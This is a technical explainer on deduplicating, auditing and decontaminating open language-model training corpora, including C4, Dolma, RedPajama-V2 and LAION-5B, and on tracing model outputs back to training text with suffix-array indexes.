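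As a simple defence, the compilers publish the hash of each item beside its address, and users discard any download that doesn't match. MD5 would still stop an attacker who buys a lapsed domain, because nobody has a practical way to make new content match the hash of an existing file. It wouldn't stop an attacker who owned the page from the start and prepared two versions with the same MD5 hash, but SHA-256 stops both attacks.

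The check also rejects harmless changes. Resizing an image or correcting a typo changes the hash, and a web page that displays today's date would fail every day. The check doesn't detect content that was already malicious when the compilers indexed it. Text corpora that point to Common Crawl's archive need the check less than those that point to the live web, because a page's archived copy stays the same when its domain changes owners.

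### Bloom filters

A set of 128-bit hashes for 113 billion documents is too large for the memory of most computers. A Bloom filter needs much less space because it doesn't store the hashes. The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. To add a document, the program uses hash functions to pick, say, seven positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To test another document, it computes that document's seven positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the document is certainly new. If all seven are 1, the document is probably a copy, but other documents may together have set those bits.

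The usual formula for a Bloom filter gives 9.6 bits per document at an error rate of 1%, the rate Weber and colleagues chose for RedPajama-V2. That is about 135 gigabytes for 113 billion documents, compared with 1.8 terabytes for the full hashes. A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy, so all its errors affect unique documents. A full filter would wrongly mark about ten million of every billion unique pages as duplicates.

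Errors become more common as the filter fills up. A filter that reaches a 1% error rate at full capacity has a rate of only about 1 in 4,000 when it is half full. Weber and colleagues started with the newest snapshot, from 2023, and worked back to 2014. If they used a single filter for the whole run, most of the wrongly marked pages will be from older snapshots. RedPajama-V2 still contains those pages, because it only lists the duplicates. A pipeline that deletes duplicates straight away can lose a unique page from 2014 because the filter wrongly marked it as a copy.

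A Bloom filter also makes auditing harder because it doesn't record which documents set which bits. An auditor can use a stored hash to find other documents with the same hash, but a program using a Bloom filter can't report which earlier document a suspected copy matched. To check the match, the auditor has to go back and compute full hashes.

Soldaini and colleagues used a Bloom filter to remove duplicates from Dolma in three passes. Checking for repeated web addresses removed 53.2% of documents, checking the text of the remaining documents removed 14.9%, and the last pass removed 18.7% of paragraphs. The first check takes the least computation but is also the crudest. A newspaper's front page keeps the same address while its text changes every day, so two crawls of it count as copies even if they have no story in common.

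### MinHash: finding near-copies

Exact hashes can't match two copies of a news story that differ only in the website's footer. Most projects find such near-copies with MinHash, an algorithm that Andrei Broder described in 1997. It starts by cutting each document into short overlapping pieces, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of different shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together, and it runs from 0 to 1.

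One version of the café page from the previous section says "Open Monday to Friday, closed Sunday" and the other says "Open from Monday to Friday, closed on Sunday". If every pair of neighbouring words is a shingle, the first page has 11 shingles and the second has 13. They share 9 of the 15 different shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 9/15, or 0.6.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity without comparing the lists of shingles. Suppose we give each of the 15 word pairs a random number and write down the smallest number on each page. The two are equal exactly when the smallest of all 15 numbers belongs to a shared word pair. Every word pair is equally likely to have the smallest number, so this happens with probability 9/15, which is the Jaccard similarity.

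In practice a hash function supplies the random numbers, and the program repeats the process with many functions. The resulting list of smallest values is the document's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the documents' similarity. For two documents with a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.035 with 128 functions and by about 0.13 with 10. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* lists projects that used from 10 to 450 functions.

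Comparing every signature with every other would still take too long. The program therefore cuts each signature into b bands of r values, and compares two documents only if they agree on every value in at least one band. The probability of that follows in three steps, for a pair with similarity s:

- The two agree on all r values of one particular band with probability s^r.
- They fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
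- They agree on at least one band, and so become a candidate pair, with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Weber and colleagues used 9 bands of 13 values in their training experiments. At a similarity of 0.8, a single band matches with probability 0.8^13, or 0.055. The chance that at least one of the nine matches is 1 − 0.945^9, or about 40%.

The table applies the formula to the settings of four projects. One is MixMinMatch, a method for combining existing corpora, which Alrashed and Orabona (2025) tested on Arabic, Turkish and Hindi in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*.

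| Similarity of the pair | Nordic Pile (2 bands of 5) | RedPajama-V2 (9 of 13) | MixMinMatch (14 of 8) | Dolma 3 (26 of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 1% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 8% | 56% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 40% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A pair is more likely to match when there are more bands, and less likely when each band is longer. RedPajama-V2's settings therefore miss most pairs with a similarity of 0.8, while MixMinMatch's find nearly all of them. MixMinMatch's settings also select many pairs with a similarity of 0.7, so Alrashed and Orabona estimate each candidate pair's similarity from the full signatures and reject pairs below 0.8.

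Öhman and colleagues also check their candidates, and count a pair as duplicates if its similarity is above 0.5. The Nordic Pile can still contain pairs more similar than that, because with only two bands, a pair at 0.6 has a 15% chance of reaching the check. The chance is probably somewhat higher for documents with many near-copies, because each copy is another chance to find a match.

Thresholds from different projects are also hard to compare because the projects define shingles differently. A shingle is 10 characters long in the Nordic Pile, 5 characters in MixMinMatch, five tokens in Dolma 3 and 13 words in RedPajama-V2. Changing one word in the middle of a document alters up to 13 of its 13-word shingles. Changing ten scattered words in a 500-word article lowers its similarity to the original, measured with these shingles, to 0.58, although 98% of the words are the same. The café's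 12-word page is too short to contain a 13-word shingle.

The last step is to group the matching documents. If A matches B and B matches C, most programs put all three in one group and keep a single document, even when A and C are not very similar. A long chain of slightly different pages can therefore be reduced to one page. Ai2 guards against this with a second check inside each group. In groups of fewer than 500 documents, its software computes the actual similarity of every pair. That would take too long in larger groups, so it runs MinHash again with 200 bands of 31 values. Under these much stricter settings, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has only an 18% chance of matching, compared with 90% in the first round. Which document a program keeps from each group also affects whether anyone can rebuild the corpus.

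### Memory limits and missed copies

Even with bands, MinHash needs a lot of storage and time. *LSHBloom* (2024) estimates that the usual index for 5 billion documents would need just over 277 terabytes of storage and 200 days. This is a straight-line projection from tests on at most 39 million documents, so it is only a rough guide to one implementation. *LSHBloom* proposes keeping the bands in Bloom filters instead, and reports similar accuracy at about the speed of a much simpler method. The drawback, as with any Bloom filter, is that the program learns that a document has a near-copy but not which document the near-copy is.

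Most projects save memory by splitting the corpus into parts, called shards. Öhman and colleagues had machines with at most 256 gigabytes of memory, and their software needed about three times as much memory as the size of the data, so they never processed more than 80 gigabytes at once. They split the Swedish text into nine shards and processed every pair together, which took 36 runs. They split the English text into ten shards and processed each separately, because its sources had already been deduplicated. They therefore missed near-copies in different English shards.

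Ai2 divided Dolma 3's web pages into 32 shards for this step and did not compare pages across shards. If it assigned pages at random, two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard, and about 32 copies of a page with a thousand near-copies would remain. The step still removed roughly 3 billion documents, which suggests that many pages had very large numbers of near-copies.

*DataComp-LM* measured how many copies such shortcuts leave behind by running MinHash over whole datasets that had already been deduplicated. The new run would have removed another 45% of documents from its own reproduction of RefinedWeb, which had gone through MinHash in 16 shards. It would have removed 36% from a version of Dolma that had gone through only exact deduplication, not counting empty documents. That version had about 600 million empty documents, probably because the removal of repeated paragraphs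 had emptied them after the check for duplicate documents. *DataComp-LM* suggests that leftover copies might do little harm, perhaps because only large amounts of duplication hurt a model, or perhaps because very thorough deduplication also removes many good documents.

### What Ai2 removed from Dolma 3

Ai2 used exact hashes, MinHash and a search for repeated passages to remove 75% of the web documents that had passed its filters. Its software attached a 128-bit hash to each document during the filtering run, which cost about $11,300 in computing. Ai2 then removed identical documents within each of the 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which took out 24%, and then across all snapshots, which took out another 43% of the original number. So most of the exact copies came from different crawls, as you would expect if crawlers keep returning to pages that don't change.

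Jaccard similarity can miss a passage copied into a much longer document. If a 3,000-word page quotes a 300-word article in full, their similarity is at most about 0.1, and MinHash will almost never match them. To find such passages, Ai2 built suffix arrays, which are sorted indexes of every position in the text, and searched each shard for runs of at least 500 bytes that occur more than once. This step removed 14% of the remaining text but only about 100 million whole documents.

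*Olmo 3* gives two accounts of what happened to those passages. The main text describes a method that preserves at least one occurrence of each, but the appendix describes removing all occurrences in some cases. If the appendix is correct, a widely copied text, such as a standard licence or a famous speech, may be missing from the corpus altogether.

### Copies as a sign of quality

*Olmo 3* cites earlier research that found a larger number of copies to be a weak sign that a document is good. One plausible reason is that people keep good pages online for years and republish good articles. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that Ai2's thorough deduplication discards this signal, and explains that Ai2 wanted a clean pool first, from which it could repeat the documents that a quality classifier scored highly. A pipeline can keep the signal by storing the number of copies before it deletes them. For 9.7 billion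 documents, a four-byte count for each would take up 39 gigabytes, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the text.

Brandizzi and colleagues instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot and language, citing research that found this preserves more diversity than deduplicating everything together. Under their approach, a page that stays online through 20 snapshots can remain in the corpus 20 times, which gives long-lived pages extra weight.

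MixMinMatch instead counts how many separate corpora contain a document. Alrashed and Orabona pool existing corpora (seven of them for Arabic), label each document with its source, and group near-copies with MinHash. They keep one document from each group that includes at least two sources. They reason that each corpus had its own filters, so a document that passed several sets of filters is more likely to be good. For Arabic, deduplication reduced 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion, of which 54.1 billion came from documents found in two or more corpora.

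To test the idea, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each version. The scores below are benchmark averages, rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect result.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Only documents in two or more corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
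| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

The matched documents beat the best single corpus in all three languages. The middle column is a better baseline for judging matching, because pooling and deduplicating alone also helped in two of the languages. Against that baseline, the matched documents did clearly better only in Arabic. They did about the same in Turkish and slightly worse in Hindi.

The corpora are also less independent than the argument requires. Many of them draw on Common Crawl, and CulturaX was partly built from the multilingual version of C4. C4 and CulturaX have the largest overlap of any two Arabic sources, 9.16 billion tokens, and CulturaX may have inherited much of it from C4. A document can also be good without appearing in several corpora. ArabicWeb24 was the best single Arabic corpus, yet 93.8% of its documents survived deduplication against the other six. Alrashed and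 Orabona accept this, describing agreement between corpora as sufficient but not necessary evidence of quality.

The number of sources that contain a document takes almost no extra work to compute, whatever its value as a filter, because anyone who combines corpora has to group the near-copies anyway. Alrashed and Orabona release this count with each document, so users can require three sources instead of two. A list of the sources would be more useful for an audit, because an author who wants a text removed could see which other corpora hold a copy.

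### Same meaning, different words

All these methods compare characters or words, so they miss copies that use different ones, such as translations. A Swedish version of the café page might read "Café Luna, Malmö. Färskt bröd i dag. Öppet måndag till fredag, stängt söndag." The Swedish and English pages share only two of their 21 distinct word pairs, "Café Luna" and "Luna Malmö", which gives a similarity of about 0.1. At that similarity, MixMinMatch's settings would make the two a candidate pair about once in ten million tries. The Nordic Pile's pipeline would never compare them, because it deduplicates each language separately.

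Hash matching can miss a paraphrase in the same language just as easily. If a developer removes a test question from the training data by its hash, a reworded copy stays in, and so does a forum post that explains the answer. The same is true of a review that retells a novel's plot, or a summary of a dangerous laboratory protocol.

Near-copy detection can also group documents that differ in important ways. About 7% of the near-copies that Öhman and colleagues found were computer-generated maths exercises, which made up some of the largest groups. Exercises that differ only in their numbers have nearly identical text but different answers, and a model needs many such examples to learn arithmetic.

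Finding texts with the same meaning requires a model that converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. This takes far more computation than hashing. Weber and colleagues used embeddings to group RedPajama-V2's pages by topic, but only for a sample of 2 million of its 113 billion documents. Embeddings are also weaker evidence of copying. Two reports of the same football match may have very similar embeddings even if neither writer saw the other's work, so somebody has to judge whether one is a copy.

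## What have audits of open corpora found?

Google built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. It published the scripts, which cost thousands of dollars to run, but little documentation of the resulting corpus. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released a copy that anyone could download, with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, and carried out one of the first audits of a web-scale corpus.

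"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" identified C4's sources mostly from one metadata field, the URL. By token count, the largest source was patents.google.com, and patents.com was also in the top ten. US military websites supplied 33.9 million tokens. Google's patent site uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require another language. That fraction is an upper bound on the translated share, since some of these offices also accept English translations. Some older patents had gone through text recognition before translation, so their English contains errors from both steps.

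Dodge and colleagues also used URLs to estimate when C4's pages were written and where they were hosted. The Internet Archive's records for a sample of a million URLs suggested that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, although the Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's URLs. In another sample, 51.3% of pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4 pages for every 100 hosted in the United States. Server location is a rough guide to a page's origin, because an Indian newspaper may well rent a server in the United States.

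### Whose writing the C4 blocklist removed

Google's pipeline for C4 deleted every document that contained any word from a list of obscene words, originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without this filter and found that the filter had removed 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents but contained 21% of the tokens. Deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. Longer documents are more likely to contain at least one listed word, so they are more likely to be deleted.

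Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. They then used a statistical model to assign each document to a variety of English:

| Variety assigned by the model | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
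| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These differences are large, but the dialect labels are uncertain. The model learned to identify dialects from tweets and US census data, and web pages are not much like tweets. It labelled just 0.07% of C4 as African American English and 97.8% as White-aligned English. If one in a thousand of the White-aligned labels were wrong, those errors would outnumber all the pages labelled African American English. Pages full of slang and swearing may also be more likely to be labelled African American English and to fail the blocklist, whoever wrote them. The topic groups don't depend on the dialect model, and they show that the filter removed a lot of harmless text.

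Dodge and colleagues recommended against blocklists for web corpora. RedPajama-V2 later took a milder approach and recorded the matches without deleting the documents.

The audit also found a possible source of bias. A question-answering model built on a C4-trained model tended to choose "Jewish" over other ethnicities in favourable questions and "Arab" in unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This 7.5-point gap was only 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. Comparing the sources again required URLs. Dodge and colleagues note that they had not shown that the text caused the model's behaviour, which would require training a second model on different text.

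### Ten corpora and one set of tools

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the same sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, which made such audits easier to compare. They hashed each text with MD5 to find duplicates. About half of the documents in the first RedPajama corpus had at least one exact copy, as did 139 million of the Pile's 211 million documents.

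The second figure overstates the waste. The 139 million documents fall into 64.6 million groups, and deduplication would keep one from each, removing 74 million documents, or 35% of the Pile. The Pile's compilers had also repeated some sources on purpose. The copies in OSCAR, another web corpus, look more like an accident. Its most common text, which appeared 1.8 million times, was a forum's notice that users must register before logging in.

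Character counts helped audits find truncated and template-generated documents. Document lengths should form a smooth curve, but nearly 1% of the Pile's documents were exactly 8,194 characters long because someone had cut maths exercises to that length. In C4, which has no exact duplicates, similar spikes revealed pages generated from templates, including a reverse phone directory with one page for each number. The Nordic Pile stores a character count for every document, so its developers could run this check without opening the text.

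Elazar and colleagues searched each corpus for personal data using patterns that match email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and checked 100 matches of each kind per corpus by hand. They estimate that mC4-en, the English part of the multilingual C4, contains 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. In that corpus, 92% of the email matches they checked were email addresses, but only 66% of the phone matches were phone numbers. In a set of image captions, 93 of the 100 phone matches were not phone numbers. These checks measure false positives, but not how many addresses the patterns missed, such as those written as "name at example dot com".

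Ai2 was building Dolma at the time and used the findings to identify noisy repeated phrases and bugs in its first deduplication program. The results for the other corpora came after their release, when developers had already trained models on them.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.8 billion captions and links to images on the public web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had become suspicious after seeing keywords in the image descriptions.

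In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes perceptual hashes. Unlike an MD5 hash, a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Charities that handle reports of abuse keep databases of hashes of known images, so Thiel could look for matches without viewing the images. He also used exact hashes, classifiers, and searches for images similar to those already found. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

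LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023. Its account of the clean-up (LAION, 2024) gives Thiel's total as 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material. LAION also complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks.

LAION cleaned up the dataset using hashes it already had. It had hashed every image in early 2023 to guard against attackers who buy expired domains and swap the pictures. It compared those hashes with 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus 3,114 from Thiel, so nobody at LAION had to open a link. LAION removed all 2,236 links the comparison found, including Thiel's 1,008, though many were probably dead already.

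This result doesn't rule out many thousands of such links in the dataset, although LAION argues that it does. The two charities' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 matched only the hashes from Thiel. Since the charities' lists missed about half of the links, they may also have missed images that nobody has yet reported. Exact hashes would also miss resized copies of known images.

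LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Many people still had the old one, but LAION couldn't publish a list of links to delete because the list would have been a directory of abuse material. It therefore also removed tens of millions of other pairs, mostly ones that its own classifier had scored as likely to be unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. Users can compare their old copy with the new one and delete whatever is missing from it, without learning which links were illegal. This only cleans the datasets of users who do it, and it doesn't change models that developers had already trained.

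### Finding test questions in training text

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to compare models. Benchmark contamination occurs when those questions are in the training data, and it can let a model score well by memorization. Dodge and colleagues explain that this can happen when the makers of a benchmark take their material from the web, or when somebody uploads the finished benchmark to it.

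Whether a corpus counts as contaminated depends on which parts of a test item must match text in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues looked for exact copies, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. In QNLI, one of the benchmarks they checked, a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Training on a sentence without its question may help a model recognize the sentence, but doesn't expose the model to the task. Elazar and colleagues therefore counted a test item only if all parts of its input appeared in the same document. For 67 of the 82 test sets they examined, fewer than 5% of the items met that condition in any of four corpora. But the first RedPajama contained every item of COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning.

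Removing test material from a corpus is called decontamination. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues reused the Bloom filter from their deduplication software. They first filled it with passages from test material, so any paragraph that matched was probably test text. A related program, the Big Friendly Filter, uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It deletes a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the test material. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports that running this program on the first RedPajama, to protect the Pile's held-out test documents, removed 730,437 of 931 million documents, or 0.08%. Of the removed documents, 84% were from the code site GitHub and none were from the Common Crawl portion, which contains 476 million documents.

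The 80% rule suits that purpose because the test items were whole documents, but it would be a poor way to find exam questions. If a 2,000-word blog post quotes a 100-word question in full, only 88 of the post's 1,988 13-word sequences (about 4%) come from the test, so the rule would not remove the post.

Ai2 wrote a tool called decon for Olmo 3 and used it to find benchmark items in the data mix for the second stage of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a slightly modified version. The program cuts every benchmark item into n-grams, hashes them and stores them in an index that lists which items contain each one. It then scans the training documents for any 8-gram in the index. When it finds one, it scores how much of the whole item the document contains, so a copy of a question with its answer scores higher than the question alone. The length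 of the document doesn't affect the score.

The K2-Horizon team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 may be using questions that the team found and left in the data. For the 18, the team removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents. Most of the matches were near-exact copies. The software logs every line it removes, so an auditor with the log could check each removal.

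Like other hash matching, this search misses paraphrased and translated items, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the popularity of n-gram matching to its simplicity and its ability to handle very large corpora. Developers can check the much smaller datasets used in post-training more thoroughly. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that shortlists suspicious samples and has a language model judge each one. The judge distinguishes copies, paraphrases, and leaked answers or methods from samples that merely resemble the test in style. The 20,671 samples the pipeline removed were about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

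It is less clear how much leaked test questions change scores. *DataComp-LM* measured overlap between training text and a range of tests, then compared models' scores on all the questions with their scores on the questions that had little overlap. If the models had benefited from leaks, their scores on the low-overlap questions should have dropped most on the most contaminated tests, but there was no clear correlation. This is some reassurance about accidental leaks in web text, but the comparison measured overlap in tokens, so a question with a reworded copy in the training data could still count as clean.

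There are good reasons to check for leaked benchmark questions before training. Dodge and colleagues recount that OpenAI discovered a bug in its decontamination only after training GPT-3, and decided that retraining would cost too much. The Nemotron report says that developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model during training, so leaked questions can lead them to pick a worse one.

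### Counting a chatbot's stock phrase

Audits can also help explain how a model talks. Chatbots often begin answers about their own feelings with "As an AI language model". Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted such phrases in four datasets to find out at which stage of training they enter. Two are pretraining corpora, the Pile from before chatbot transcripts were common online and Dolma 1.7 from after. The other two were used in post-training Ai2's OLMo 2. One contains example dialogues, and the other contains pairs of answers with the better answer in each pair marked.

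| Text | Approximate size in tokens | Occurrences of "as an AI language model" | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 383 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2,605 billion | 742 | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues | 0.65 billion | 1,737 | 2,664 |
| Paired answers | 0.53 billion | 2,591 | 4,907 |

This audit needed only a searchable index of the two large corpora and Ai2's separate release of the data for each training stage, with no quality signals or hashes. Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the phrase from web text, and tested this on saved copies of its one-billion-parameter version. Šekrst gave the model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of pretraining, "feelings" had a share of 0.001 and "access" 0.96, much as one would expect, since people often write that they don't have access to something.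 After training on the example dialogues, "feelings" had risen to 0.25. The habit therefore came mainly from this small, deliberately assembled dataset.

Šekrst notes that Dolma 1.7 is only a stand-in for the mix OLMo 2 was trained on, so its rates are approximate for that model. This hardly affects the main finding, because the phrase is over 9,000 times as frequent in the dialogues as in Dolma, and the tests on the model itself support the same conclusion. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, "I don't have feelings" occurs 2.9 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 2.4 times in the Pile, but the order could easily be the opposite in the real mix. The count for the paired answers includes the rejected ones, so it isn't evidence that the people who chose between answers liked the phrase.

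### What these audits miss

All these audits examined what a corpus contains. Only the C4 audit also looked closely at what a filter had removed, and it covered a small part of the removals. The original snapshot had 1.1 billion English pages, of which 365 million remain in C4. The blocklist removed 30 million of the missing documents, and the audit has no similar breakdown for the other 700 million or so. A log of the filters each document failed, like the Nordic Pile's, would provide one.

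Deletions inside documents are even harder to notice. Freeburg points out that C4's rule about closing punctuation discards headings, because headings don't end in full stops. The remaining paragraphs then follow one another with no gap. The loss of a whole kind of text can be just as hard to notice. By Freeburg's count, books make up roughly 15% of the Pile but only 0.2% of Dolma, and Dolma 3 has no book source. An auditor who looked only at Dolma 3 would have no particular reason to ask about books.

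Sampling is another source of error. When Elazar and colleagues found that 66 of 100 phone-number matches were real, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 56% to 75%. In a corpus with billions of matches, that range spans hundreds of millions of phone numbers. Samples can also miss rare items entirely. A random sample of a million links from LAION-5B would have had about a one in six chance of including any of the 1,008 that Thiel identified. Checking all the links against a list of hashes was feasible, but searching a whole corpus by meaning usually isn't. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to look for test questions in Olmo 3's training data, and covered 1% of the pretraining mix. A paraphrase that occurs once in the full mix has a 1% chance of being in such a sample, and one that occurs 100 times would still be absent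 from more than a third of samples.

Finally, a match doesn't establish that a text is harmful. Dodge and colleagues observe that people can write hateful text without using any listed word, and that a slur may be friendly when a member of the group uses it. Pattern searches for personal data also miss context. They count a phone number that a café advertises on its website the same way as one in a post about where somebody's former partner now lives, which could put a person in danger. During LAION's clean-up, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. None of the images were illegal, so no hash list would have included them. LAION inspected them, could confirm the problem for only some, and removed every one that was in the dataset as a precaution.

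## Can a model's output be traced back to training documents?

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". If the developer has released the training data, anyone can search it for that phrase. Searching trillions of tokens from start to finish for every reply would take too long, so the text has to be indexed first. Ai2 uses an index called infini-gram, which is built on suffix arrays, the sorted lists Ai2 also used to find repeated passages in Dolma 3.

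### Finding a phrase in a sorted list

Take a corpus of eight words:

> fresh bread and fresh coffee and fresh bread

A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text, so this corpus has eight suffixes, one for each word. A suffix array lists their starting positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and fresh bread |
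| 2 | 3 | and fresh coffee and fresh bread |
| 3 | 8 | bread |
| 4 | 2 | bread and fresh coffee and fresh bread |
| 5 | 5 | coffee and fresh bread |
| 6 | 7 | fresh bread |
| 7 | 1 | fresh bread and fresh coffee and fresh bread |
| 8 | 4 | fresh coffee and fresh bread |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To find "fresh bread", a program starts near the middle, at row 4. That row begins with "bread", which comes before "fresh" in the alphabet, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 4 and look at the middle of what is left. It finds that rows 6 and 7 begin with the phrase, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 7 and 1. This method, called binary search, halves the number of rows left at each step, so a list of 500 billion entries takes about 40 steps.

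A real index stores the starting positions and looks up the words in the text itself. In *Infini-gram*, each token takes two bytes and each position takes five. The first RedPajama corpus, with 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 10 terabytes. A table of counts for every five-token phrase in a corpus of that size would need 28 terabytes, and it couldn't count longer phrases. Building the index took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

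### OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that uses this index to compare a chatbot's reply with the chatbot's own training data. Ai2 could offer it because it publishes that data, as it later did for Olmo 3. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply, called a span, that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A span can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
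2. It keeps the spans with the lowest unigram probability, which is the product of the frequencies of their tokens in the training data. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. A document scores higher the more words it shares with the query, especially rare ones. The query here is the user's question together with the reply.

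Selecting spans with a low unigram probability favours those that are long or contain unusual words. Five words that each make up one in 50 tokens have a unigram probability of about 1 in 300 million. Three words that each make up one in 100,000 have a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵, so the tool would rank the shorter span higher. An earlier version kept the longest spans. Switching to unigram probability raised the share of first-place documents that were relevant from 57.1% to 64.3%.

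The first step takes the most work. For each starting word in the reply, OLMoTrace finds the longest match in the training data with a single lookup, instead of searching for longer and longer phrases until a search fails. Suppose the reply is "warm bread and fresh coffee daily" and the training data is the eight-word corpus. Starting from "bread", OLMoTrace searches for the whole rest of the reply, "bread and fresh coffee daily". The corpus doesn't contain that phrase, but the search ends where it would belong in the sorted list, between rows 4 and 5. Because the list is sorted, one of these two rows must contain the longest match, so the program only has to check them. Row 4 shares the phrase's first four words and row 5 shares none, so the longest match is "bread and fresh coffee".

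The lookups starting from "and", "fresh" and "coffee" find shorter matches that end at the same word, and the program drops those matches. The lookups don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once.

The largest model that Liu and colleagues traced was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data. They timed the first three steps of tracing on 98 conversations. Replies averaged 458 tokens, and these steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply.

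Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the retrieved documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Only 63.3% of the first documents scored 2 or more, so the top result was often too general or about something else. Even these scores may be slightly too high, because they had also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool, apparently on the same conversations. On an earlier version, though, a human expert gave slightly higher scores than GPT-4o did.

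### Checking a fact with the stored URL

For a claim about the Space Needle, OLMoTrace highlights the words that match training documents and lists ten of those documents. The matches show that people have written the phrase, not that it is true. For most pretraining documents, the user can open a longer extract and find the URL of the original page. The user can then judge the source, which might be a Seattle museum or a quiz site, and read the page to see whether its author believed the sentence or quoted it to correct it.

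URLs also help to show whether ten documents come from ten independent sources. If all ten are on sites that republish press releases, one author may have written them all. Without URLs, the user would have only ten anonymous extracts. Even with a URL, the page may have changed or disappeared since the crawl.

### Would the model have written it anyway?

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the reply or a citation for it. A model could have learned about the World's Fair from hundreds of pages that word the fact differently, and might have written the same sentence without the ten documents.

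The direct way to test whether a model's output came from matching text in its training data is to delete that text and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for 50-token passages that it could complete word for word when given the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete 151,598 of them. They then deleted every exact copy of the passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

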